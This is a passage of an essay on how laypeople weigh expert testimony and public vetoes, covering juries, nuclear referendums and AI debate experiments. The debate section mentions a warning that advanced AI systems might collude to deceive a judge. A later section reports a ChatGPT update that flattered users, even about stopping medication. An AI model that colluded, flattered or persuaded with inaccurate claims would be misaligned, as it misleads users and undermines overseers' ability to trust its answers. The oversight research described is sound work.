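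If a second consultant does his own analysis and agrees, she can multiply her odds by four again, to 16:1, or about 94%. But if he always repeats what the first one said, he would have agreed whether or not the tests were sound, so she should stay at 80%. A consultant who copies half the time and does his own analysis the other half falls in between. Once the first consultant has called the tests sound, the second will agree with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if they are sound and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if they aren't. His agreement multiplies her odds by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, to 6:1, or about 86%.

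In Goldman's notation, *H* is the claim, and *X*(*H*) and *Y*(*H*) mean that experts *X* and *Y* believe it. Expert *Y* adds something to *X* only if

P(*Y*(*H*) | *X*(*H*) and *H*) > P(*Y*(*H*) | *X*(*H*) and not *H*).

*Y* must be more likely to agree with *X* when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong. *Y* can still meet this condition if he reads *X*'s reasoning, checks it for flaws and ends up agreeing, as long as he would probably have noticed a real flaw.

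The same arithmetic can make a minority more believable than a majority. Suppose ten consultants call the tests sound, but nine of them follow the tenth, while two who worked separately call them flawed. The ten together count for a factor of 4 in favour, and the two count for a factor of 16 against. The director's odds that the tests are sound are therefore 1:4, or a 20% chance. In a less tidy example, Goldman says he would not advise a novice to believe creationist scientists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

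In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but he denies that a dependent opinion is always worthless and thinks Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Copying can be informative in at least one way. If nine engineers knew two leaders' work, were free to follow either, and all chose the same one, their choice is some evidence in his favor, even if none of them tested anything. The director would need to know that they had a real choice.

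A non-specialist can learn something about whether experts reached their opinions independently. She can ask each expert whether he ran his own tests, whose data he used and where he trained. In Goldman's view, she should not assume independence if she gets no answer, because people in the same field so often learn from the same person.

### Anderson's checklist

Goldman's clues are rather abstract. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson turned similar ideas into criteria that anyone with a high school education and web access could apply. She asks whether a person is an expert, is honest and answers critics, and then whether the people who pass these tests agree with one another.

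She ranks expertise on eight levels, with laypeople at the bottom, scientists from other fields in the lower middle, and the leaders of the field at the top. The weight given to someone's testimony should rise steeply once they regularly publish research on the subject. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, cherry-picked data and quotations out of context. Her third test, epistemic responsibility, is accountability to other researchers. People fail it if they take their claims to the press before their peers have seen them, or keep repeating a claim after someone has refuted it.

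Anderson illustrates the last of these with an imaginary argument about evolution. A denier says there are no fossils between one species and another. A palaeontologist lists a series of ancestors of the whale, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils gradually move to the top of the head. The denier repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier hasn't replied to the evidence. But Anderson concedes that if he had said two of the animals were reptiles, his answer would have had the form of a rational reply. That answer would have been false, and this test would not have detected the error.

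She applied the criteria to climate change, using little more than Wikipedia and its links. One petition against the scientific consensus reportedly had 31,072 signatures. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher. Of researchers with at least 20 publications on climate, 97–98% accepted that humans were warming the planet. In 2011, a non-specialist could have worked out which side to believe in an hour.

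Anderson reports that the share of Americans who thought most scientists believed global warming was happening fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. She blames misleading news coverage, people's tendency to live and talk among those who share their politics, and what the legal scholar Dan Kahan calls cultural cognition. Kahan and his colleagues showed people photographs and impressive academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author said that global warming was a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called him a trustworthy expert, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the author said the risk was low, the figures were 51% and 86%. The credentials were the same, so people were judging the expert partly by whether they liked his conclusion.

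This is a serious objection to relying on the criteria, though not to the criteria themselves. The director has a stronger reason to use them than most newspaper readers do, because her vote counts and she may have to explain it later. But she may prefer the consultant who would let the company release its product. As with the choice of tests, she should decide how to choose between consultants before she hears their conclusions.

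Anderson's method has another limitation, which matters more for new technologies. She advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus forms, so her method works best when nearly a whole field agrees and its critics are mostly outside it. In Cambridge in 1976, well-qualified biologists opposed one another, and the director's two consultants may both be on the same rung of the ladder. The director can't suspend judgment either, since putting off the vote would delay the release.

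### What juries do with experts

Jurors have to choose between experts whether or not a consensus exists, and researchers have studied them for decades. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago had the judges in 3,576 criminal trials record what the jury decided and how they themselves would have decided without it. If a hung jury counts as half a conviction and half an acquittal, judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases (64% to convict and 14% to acquit). In 19% the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in 3% it convicted someone the judge would have acquitted.

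Much of the 78% agreement could have arisen by chance, because judges and juries both favored conviction in most cases. The judges would have convicted in 83% of cases, and the juries did so in 67%. If each had decided at random at those rates, they would still have agreed about 61% of the time (0.83 × 0.67 + 0.17 × 0.33).

Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues (2005) partly repeated Kalven and Zeisel's study with more than 300 criminal trials in four American cities and counties, and found that judges and juries agreed at essentially the same rate. Kalven and Zeisel had found that juries disagreed with judges about as often in cases the judges called easy as in those they called difficult, though more often when the evidence was evenly balanced. Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complex evidence explained disagreement. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod (1994) also found no such effect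 in a study of 160 civil and criminal trials.

These data give little support to the popular belief that juries cannot cope with scientific testimony. But a judge is an expert in law, not in toxicology or DNA, so when judge and jury agree about a scientific dispute, they may both have believed the wrong witness. Many of the trials involved no such dispute. American judges also exclude some experts, so juries choose only between witnesses who have already been screened. Goldman describes how, from 1923 to 1993, the governing test was whether a method had gained general acceptance in its field, and how the Supreme Court then replaced this with several criteria, including peer review.

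Experiments come closer to the director's problem, because the researchers know how good the expert's evidence is. Joel Cooper and colleagues (1996) showed mock jurors a video of a lawsuit in which a worker blamed a chemical for his illness. When his expert used highly technical language, jurors believed him more if he had distinguished credentials. When he spoke plainly, his credentials made little difference. Jurors apparently judged the content when they could follow it and relied on credentials when they couldn't. That is sensible, but it means they are least able to judge the evidence when it is most difficult. They also notice some flaws in the content but miss others. Bradley McAuliff and colleagues (2009) gave 248 people a trial summary in which an expert described his own research. They rated him lower if his study had no control group, but not if it had a confounding factor or if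 the experimenter's expectations could have biased it.

Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors notice such flaws, varying both the quality of one expert's research and what the opposing expert said about it. Hearing an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of all the expert evidence, but no better at telling good from bad. A juror who discounts all expert evidence is in the same position as a board whose refusals are unrelated to harm. However, mock jurors usually read a transcript alone, while a real jury has twelve people who hear days of testimony, and one of them may notice the flaw.

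### Judges who hear two AI systems argue

AI researchers study the same problem because, if AI systems come to know more than the people who supervise them, those people will need some way to tell a true answer from a plausible but false one. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a technique called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie.

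The best-known early success came from Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions about long stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of a language model that had read the story each defended one answer over several rounds, before a judge who had not read it. Human judges picked the right answer 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. Weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

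These judges had an important advantage because the software marked a debater's quotation from the story as verified if it matched the text word for word. A judge could therefore be sure that a quoted passage existed. She could not tell whether the next paragraph changed its meaning, but the opposing debater had read that paragraph and had an incentive to quote it if it did.

The gains shrank when the judge could already see everything the debaters saw. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, and found that under this condition it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Khan's debates mostly helped with access rather than training. They gave the judge evidence she had not seen, which is easier than giving her a skill she lacks.

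Recent experiments have tested judges who lack the skill. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. In one condition, judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. Some began with a false belief about the subject, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another condition, a single AI consultant argued for one of the two statements and judges could question it. Accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. A director who hears only from the company's safety team is in a similar position to the judges in this second condition.

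The result for debate is encouraging but modest. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start out wrong, so with only about a hundred people in each condition, 57.6% accuracy is hard to distinguish from chance. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. When the researchers combined this group with others who had read the same kind of debate, judgments made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgments were that confident.

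Debate did less for AI judges. The last three rows of this table show models to which the researchers had given no false beliefs:

| Judge | What the experiment supplied for checking claims | Accuracy without or before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Khan) | Verified quotations | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker AI (Khan) | Verified quotations | 48% | 76% |
| People (Carro and colleagues) | Nothing beyond the arguments | 41.3% | 57.6% |
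| GPT-5.2 (Carro and colleagues) | Nothing beyond the arguments | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro and colleagues) | Nothing beyond the arguments | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B (Carro and colleagues) | Nothing beyond the arguments | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall was statistically significant for Gemma, a small open model, but not for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemma would have done much better without the arguments.

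Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges, and their results support Goldman's point about copying. Groups of people who voted separately after the debate reached 62.5%, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion added nothing to what group members had gained from the debate. Panels of copies of the same AI model did no better with seven members than with three. When these copies discussed a case, members in the minority tended to give in, and those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. But discussion improved seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%.

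*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied programming and logic problems, where a judge can test an objection itself. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution, because the critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

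In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge stopped checking the critic's claims and merely summarised them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the judges were all machines, but it is easy to imagine a company director making the same mistake, noting that "the consultants disagreed" and moving on. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first objection, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

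All these experiments assume that the two sides really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Two human consultants who both hope for more work from the company could do something similar without discussing it.

### Persuading and informing

Khan found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges, which might suggest that persuasion is harmless when both sides are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues first released in June 2026, gives reasons to worry about cases where only one side is. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then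 rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

The human persuaders had every encouragement. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and who chose the topics, got paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. These are the average shifts in opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated:

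| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but it did not close the gap. In the fourth study, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

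Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When they limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The effect faded to 1.9 points among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, but that is too late to help a board that must vote within days.

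The study undermines the idea that a judge can rely on how convincing an argument feels. It does not show that debate fails, because each participant heard one persuader and no opponent, on policy questions that have no answer key. That is closer to the single consultant in Carro's experiment. The listeners were also strangers with nothing at stake, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0).

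A persuader can change a non-specialist's mind without informing her. He informs her only if he gives her something she would have been less likely to receive if his claim were false. Suppose a skilled advocate convinces his listeners 75% of the time when he is right and 70% when he is wrong. A non-specialist who starts at 50% and finds herself convinced should move only to about 52% (75/145). If he instead shows her a document of a kind that turns up in 75% of cases when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, she should move to about 94% (75/80), even if he presents it badly. As advocates get better at defending false claims, being convinced loses what little value it has as evidence, while the document keeps its value as long as they cannot forge it.

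This explains much of the pattern in the experiments. Khan's judges could rely on the quotations, and Elasky's could run the program on the critic's input. Carro's judges mostly had to choose between two rival accounts, and they improved less. The same point also suggests that the director should ask the second consultant for a demonstration. If he thinks the tests miss dangerous uses, he can show her by getting the model to give dangerous help that the tests did not detect. She will need a third person to confirm that the help is real, but that question is much narrower than which consultant is the better scientist.

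This approach won't settle every dispute. The consultants may agree about what the model said but disagree about whether it would bring an amateur any closer to a weapon. She may then have to decide without knowing whom to believe, but she can still compare the risk with her threshold for refusing. If she still counts a serious harm as 50 times as bad as a needless delay, that threshold is about 2%. Suppose she gives the pessimist only a one in ten chance of being right, and he puts the probability of harm at 30%. That alone makes her own estimate at least 3%, so she should vote no. But if she gave that much weight to everyone with a doctorate, any of them could block anything by offering a high enough estimate, so she still has to judge whether the pessimist deserves even one chance in ten.

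## When the public holds the veto

A voter who can't tell which expert to believe can still vote no. This helps only if the refusals stop harmful projects noticeably more often than useful ones. Some of the best evidence comes from nuclear facilities, because Austria, the United States and Sweden have each given people outside the industry a formal chance to refuse one. Austrian voters rejected a finished power station in 1978. The governor of Nevada rejected a waste repository in 2002, and Congress overruled him. The Swedish municipality of Östhammar could have refused a repository in 2020, but accepted it.

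### The reactor that never started

In 1969, the Austrian government approved a nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna. According to the House of Austrian History's *Nuclear Power Plants in Austria*, a debate about the plant's dangers began only in 1976, when the government was planning to switch it on.

Austrian voters could not call a referendum themselves. Austria-Forum's *Volksabstimmung* explains that a law goes to a referendum if a majority of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, votes for one. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Socialist who supported the plant, had long opposed holding a referendum on it. According to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, a history of Austria's rejection of nuclear power, he changed his mind in 1978 because the conservative People's Party had declared the safety questions unresolved and his own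 party did not want to take sole responsibility for starting the plant.

By then, voters had heard a good deal about nuclear power. In 1976 the government had launched an information campaign, assuming that people opposed it because they knew too little about it. The government sent experts around the country to present both sides to undecided audiences, but opponents filled the halls instead, and the national press reported on ordinary citizens challenging the experts' authority. Advertising was less balanced. A television advertisement quoted in the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* told viewers that they now knew much more and that "nobody can frighten you with radiation".

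The plant's supporters far outspent its opponents. The Nuclear Heritage Network's *Anti-nuclear Movement in Austria*, an account by opponents of the plant, puts the state-owned utilities' spending at 30 million schillings, then about $2 million. Industry, the trade unions and the Socialist Party spent tens of millions more, while the opponents relied on their own savings. According to the same account, opponents used parliamentary hearings to expose doubts about the plant's site and construction, and to show that nobody had studied how radioactivity would spread through the environment.

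On 5 November 1978, 50.5% voted against starting the plant, on a turnout of 64.1%. About 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million separated the two sides.

It is hard to say how much the result was a judgement on the reactor. Bayer thinks the People's Party decided the result by telling its supporters to follow their consciences, because many who favoured nuclear power then stayed at home. Kreisky had also hinted that he might resign if he lost. According to the House of Austrian History's *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, this made People's Party politicians campaign harder against the plant. PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, disputes that Kreisky's hint decided the vote, citing a survey of 1,500 people in the summer of 1980 in which 52.5% still opposed the plant. But a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so that majority is barely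 distinguishable from a tie. Bayer reports that opinion moved clearly towards starting the plant in the years that followed.

In December 1978 parliament unanimously banned generating electricity from nuclear energy. Unions and Socialists kept trying to revive the plant until March 1985, when an attempt to hold a second referendum failed and the shareholders agreed to liquidate the company. The Chernobyl accident a year later ended the debate over the plant, which has never run.

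### Nevada is overruled

Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, a state could object if the president chose it for a repository for highly radioactive waste. The objection would stop the project unless a simple majority in each house of Congress passed a resolution approving the site, and the president signed it, within 90 days of continuous session.

In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only one site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. By 2002 the department had spent 12 years and $6.8 billion on the research, according to PBS (2002), and Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham called the site scientifically sound. Nevada had far less money, though the 1982 law gave it federal grants for its own reviews. When Governor Kenny Guinn filed his objection on 8 April 2002, he called the project a product of "extremely bad science, extremely bad law, and extremely bad public policy" (American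 Institute of Physics, 2002).

The House overrode him by 306 votes to 117. The Congressional Research Service (2002) records that the Senate voted 60–39 to take up the matter and then approved the site by voice vote. President George W. Bush signed the resolution on 23 July, ending Nevada's veto after 106 days.

Supporters of the repository argued, CBS News reported, that the waste posed a greater risk if it stayed at more than 130 places around the country, including 103 commercial reactors. None of those reactors was in Nevada, which would have taken the waste from other states' power stations.

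Physics Today's *Senate Approves Yucca Mountain, but Nevada Continues to Fight* (2002) gave December 2004 as the expected date for the department's licence application. In the summer of 2004 a federal appeals court, in a case that Nevada had joined, threw out a safety standard that covered only the first 10,000 years. The department applied in 2008. By then Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had fought the repository for years, was the Senate majority leader. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped paying for the project. The repository has never opened, and the waste is still at the power stations. Nevada's formal veto failed within months, but lawsuits and a powerful senator had much the same effect as a successful veto.

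### Östhammar says yes

Östhammar, on the coast north of Stockholm, has about 22,400 inhabitants. It already had the Forsmark nuclear power plant and a repository for short-lived waste when SKB, the nuclear industry's waste company, chose Forsmark in 2009 as the site for burying Sweden's spent fuel. According to World Nuclear News' *Swedish municipality gives approval for fuel repository*, the Environmental Code gave the municipality the power to veto SKB's application. Under the code, the government can override a veto of a nuclear waste facility of exceptional national importance if no other site is suitable, but that is a much harder test than a simple majority in Congress.

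The municipality used outside money to prepare for the decision. In *Östhammar and the Repository* (Sjöberg, 2024), the mayor lists this financing, which covered staff and "educating politicians", among the key factors in its work. The municipality employed civil servants to follow the project and had a committee to inform the public. It also had an interest in the outcome, since SKB and the power plant are two of its largest private employers. The UK government's *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility* reports an annual poll in which 82% of local respondents favoured the repository in 2020.

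The council had to decide while experts were still arguing about whether the copper canisters SKB planned to use for the fuel would last long enough. A Swedish environmental court had raised that question, and the radiation safety regulator was satisfied with SKB's answers by 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish regulator maintains positive repository assessment*. *Östhammars community tells the government they accept the repository for spent fuel* (2020), by MKG, an environmental group critical of SKB, reports that some councillors asked why the municipality was in such a hurry and wanted to wait for a review of the results of an underground experiment known as LOT. But on 13 October 2020 the council voted yes by 38 to 7, with three abstentions.

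The council could not know every permit condition when it voted, because the court was to set them only after the government approved the project, which it did in January 2022 (Government Offices of Sweden, *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel*, 2022). Sjöberg says the municipality wants the conditions stated clearly before it makes a veto decision. The court issued the permit in October 2024, and SKB began work on the site in January 2025.

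| | Zwentendorf | Yucca Mountain | Östhammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could refuse | Voters, once parliament called a referendum | The governor, unless Congress overrode him | The municipal council, except in an extreme case |
| Information and money | A national campaign, with most of the money on the "yes" side | $6.8 billion of federal study, plus grants to the state | Outside funding for local staff and training |
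| Decision | 50.5% against | Objection filed, then overridden 306–117 and 60–39 | 38–7 in favour |
| Result | Never operated | Never opened | Under construction |

### What the threat of refusal changed

Of the three countries, Sweden provides the clearest evidence that developers will change their plans to avoid a refusal.

In the early 1980s SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, wanted to find the best rock in the country for a waste repository. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Stakeholder involvement in Swedish nuclear waste management* (2007) describes how drilling teams went to about ten places, often without telling residents why. Some residents protested, and the nuclear agencies thought they were emotional and knew too little to judge the work. At Kynnefjäll, on the west coast, residents guarded the approach roads day and night from April 1980 until February 2000, and nobody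 ever drilled there. At two other sites SKB called the police to remove protesters, until the environment minister told the industry to stop.

SKB ended the drilling programme in 1985. It then announced that many places in Sweden had suitable rock, so other factors, especially local acceptance, could matter more. It looked for municipalities willing to be studied. It left two, Storuman and Malå, after their residents voted no in 1995 and 1997. The last two candidates, Oskarshamn and Östhammar, already had nuclear plants.

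The willing municipalities could bargain. Oskarshamn accepted an underground research laboratory only after SKB guaranteed that it would never store waste there. Municipalities could also pay for their own reviews from the national nuclear waste fund, which nuclear operators finance. From 2005 the fund also supported environmental groups, including MKG, so Östhammar's councillors could hear from critics with the time to study SKB's reports. In 2009 the industry promised the two finalists investments worth 1.5 to 2 billion kronor, with three quarters going to the municipality that did not get the repository.

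SKB, the Swedish developer, changed its plan, and the industry paid for people to criticise it. But it isn't obvious that the change made the repository safer. Government reviewers complained that SKB had generalised about Swedish rock from a few local investigations. SKB replied that good engineering mattered more than finding the best rock. That may be true, but the argument also suited SKB very well, because it had just been driven away from several sites. Consent decided which places were on the shortlist. Once SKB had two willing municipalities, it chose Forsmark largely because the rock there had fewer fractures that carried water.

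The threat of refusal had much less effect in Austria. By the time voters had a veto, the plant was already built and could not be moved, so its supporters could only try to persuade people. They weren't always open about what they were doing. After opponents discovered plans for a secret delivery of fuel, the authorities flew it in by helicopter in January 1978. In Nevada, the Department of Energy could overcome the state's refusal by persuading Congress, and it had no second site to offer.

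These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the veto, because Östhammar had lived with reactors for decades and had jobs to gain, while Nevada had no nuclear power plant. But a veto seems more likely to improve a project if it comes early, is hard to override, and leaves the developer free to go elsewhere.

### Collingridge's dilemma

An early veto has its own drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised decision-makers to prefer technologies they could correct later, and to learn about mistakes quickly.

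In 1969 Austria could have cancelled the Zwentendorf nuclear plant for little more than the cost of the plans, but hardly anybody wanted to. Even in the early 1970s, more than half of the people living in the region supported the plant and over 30% were indifferent. By 1978, when millions of people had an opinion, the plant had already been built for about 5.2 billion schillings. Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant's *After the Referendum* puts the total cost by the time of the plant's liquidation at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, including maintenance. Some of that money paid for keeping the plant ready in case politicians changed their minds.

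Austria debated the plant late partly because it failed to listen to the people who warned about it early. About 200 of them travelled to Zwentendorf to protest in 1970. In 1972 a campaigner named Walter Soyka came to the planning hearing with authority to speak for more than 900 people, and the state police had him removed from the room. The government also assumed for years that it could send its nuclear waste abroad, and found out only during the 1976 campaign that it could not, though someone could have asked about this in 1969.

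The referendum also does not quite fit the second half of the dilemma. Voters decided after the money to build the plant had been spent, but they still did not know what the plant would do, because it had never run. They voted a few months before the accident at Three Mile Island and more than seven years before Chernobyl. But stopping the plant before it started was much cheaper than stopping it afterwards would have been, since nobody had to dismantle a radioactive reactor.

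Voters should have considered whether the electricity the plant could still produce was worth the remaining costs and risks. The schillings spent on construction should not have decided the vote, because they were gone whatever the result. Voters who said it would be a waste not to use the plant had a good point only if they meant the electricity.

### The price of saying no

Critics of public vetoes object that a refusal always has consequences. In the example of the board with a veto, a refusal counted as zero, but refusing a repository leaves waste beside the reactors, and refusing a power station means finding electricity elsewhere or doing without. If each refusal in that example left behind harm worth more than 36, the board would do better to approve everything. Vetoes also favor existing hazards, which usually need no new permission. Austrians voted on a reactor in 1978, but not on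 the coal plants already running.

Critics also complain that a veto gives the decision to people with a local interest. In Austria, support was higher in industrial centres than in farming areas. Vorarlberg, the province that had just fought a Swiss plan for a reactor near its border, voted 84.4% against Zwentendorf, while Burgenland, at the other end of the country, voted 59.8% in favour. A local interest can also favour approval. When SKB applied in 1982 to build the repository for short-lived waste at Forsmark, Sweden's largest nature conservation society warned that the site was upstream of the outer archipelago, including the Finnish islands of Åland. The islanders had no vote in Östhammar, the municipality that includes Forsmark, and its council said a municipality had to trust the experts.

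The best estimate of the harm that can follow when a country rejects nuclear power comes from Germany. Its government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, and later closed the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) used hourly data to model how each power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity, and estimated the extra air pollution and the deaths it caused. An earlier version, from 2019, put the toll at about 1,100 deaths a year and the total cost at about $12 billion a year. The published version lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion, most of it still from deaths. They concluded that the closures were worthwhile only for someone who greatly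 overestimated the risk or cost of a nuclear accident.

Defenders of the public veto can reply that politicians closed the German reactors without a referendum, so the study measures the harm of replacing nuclear power with coal, not the quality of lay judgement. This is true, but Austrian voters faced a similar choice and could have made the same mistake. A better reply is that the estimate depends on what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. If the closures encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power faster, the study overstates the harm. It also provides little evidence about later years, when there was less coal to burn. Supporters of the closures add that years without an accident are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster, though the same uncertainty makes it hard for them to show that the closures saved anyone.

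The harm from Austria's refusal is less certain. In 1987 a coal-fired station opened at Dürnrohr, close to Zwentendorf, to replace it and use its power lines. In a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. If Zwentendorf's 700 megawatts had run 80% of the time, it would have produced about 4.9 terawatt-hours a year, and replacing all of that with average European coal power would have killed about 120 people a year. The real figure was probably above zero but much lower than that, because Dürnrohr had modern filters and also burned gas, and Austria gets most of its electricity from rivers. Several German reactors of the same design as Zwentendorf ran for decades without an accident that harmed the public.

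Judging by that record, Austrian voters probably stopped a plant that would have done more good than harm, though neither they nor the engineers could have been sure of this in 1978. Sweden's towns seem to have used their power better, since the country is now building a repository that most people living nearby want. Three cases are too few to show how often public vetoes stop the right things, but they do count against the claim that people always refuse when they can.

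### Voting on data centres

The closest most people have come to a veto over AI is a vote on a data centre, a building that houses the computers for training and running AI models. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 25 data-centre projects after local opposition in 2025, about four times as many as in 2024, according to Heatmap Pro, a research service that follows local disputes over energy projects. Opponents mentioned water most often, and also worried about electricity bills and noise. Data Center Watch, another tracking project, counted $98 billion worth of projects that opponents had helped to block or delay in the second quarter of 2025 alone, though the delayed projects may still go ahead.

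Most of the refusals came from councils. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large complex linked to Amazon, after residents objected to its demand for water and power and to the secrecy around it. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system that would use much less water. The council of Chandler, also in Arizona, voted 7–0 against a data centre that December. In February 2026 the council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, dropped a data centre from a redevelopment plan after residents complained about water and electricity. Referendums have been rarer. Residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a large data centre was going up, successfully petitioned for an April 2026 vote on whether the city should need voters' approval before creating large tax-incentive districts.

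These votes decide what happens to land, power, water and sometimes taxes, but not how an AI model behaves, such as whether it gives dangerous medical advice. If Tucson refuses a data centre, the company can train the same model in another state, and people in Tucson can still use it. A council also has no way to approve a building on condition that the models inside it pass a safety test, and would struggle to enforce such a condition if it could set one. Residents can judge noise and water bills from experience, so these are sensible subjects for a local vote.

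### Pooling reports of harm

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for the public to watch AI systems after release. It resembles fire-alarm oversight, but the alarm goes off when many people report similar problems rather than when one person complains.

An organiser chooses a system, such as a bank's algorithm for deciding who gets a loan, and decides who may report on it, in this case the applicants. The organiser could be the bank, a client that uses the system, or an outside body such as a charity or regulator. An applicant who thinks the algorithm treated her unfairly then sends a report with some details about herself. She does not need to know how the algorithm works or prove that it discriminated.

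The organiser next looks for patterns. Suppose members of a minority make up 10% of applicants but send 25% of the reports. They report at three times the rate of everyone else (25/10 compared with 75/90). This could mean that the algorithm treats them worse or they are more willing to complain. If the organiser has good reason to think they are at most twice as likely to report the same treatment, willingness to complain can't explain the whole gap. The organiser must also allow for chance, because someone who checks the figures every day will eventually see an odd pattern even in a fair system. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest statistical tests designed for repeated checking.

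Finally, the organiser acts if the pattern is strong enough. An outside group might collect evidence for a discrimination case. If a hospital found that its AI note-taker often got medication schedules wrong, it could warn its doctors and complain to the manufacturer. An AI company could withdraw a faulty update.

The proposal borrows from older systems. The American vaccine reporting system, VAERS, collects reports of medical problems after vaccination to detect problems that are reported unusually often. Its reports helped show that the raised risk of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated among younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also collects complaints, but it passes each one to the bank or lender, which must reply. Outside researchers have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or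 law that came from analysing them together.

Something similar happened informally in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users and agree with them, even when they talked about stopping their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after people began posting examples online. The posts worked partly because many were funny or shocking. Examples of a fault that affects only people with a rare illness, or speakers of a minority language, are unlikely to spread in the same way. Around the same time, users and their families described delusions that had developed over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues note that these accounts produced no comparable public response from OpenAI, though they accept that this problem was harder to fix.

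The idea has weaknesses. People may not know that they can report, or may not bother, and organised groups could flood the system with false reports. A company that runs its own system can ignore the results or keep them private. An outside organiser has only the reports to go on and often runs out of money. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation collected data from YouTube users on videos they regretted watching. YouTube discussed the findings in public but never said whether they had led it to change its recommendations. Dai and colleagues know of no widely used public system for AI of the kind they describe.

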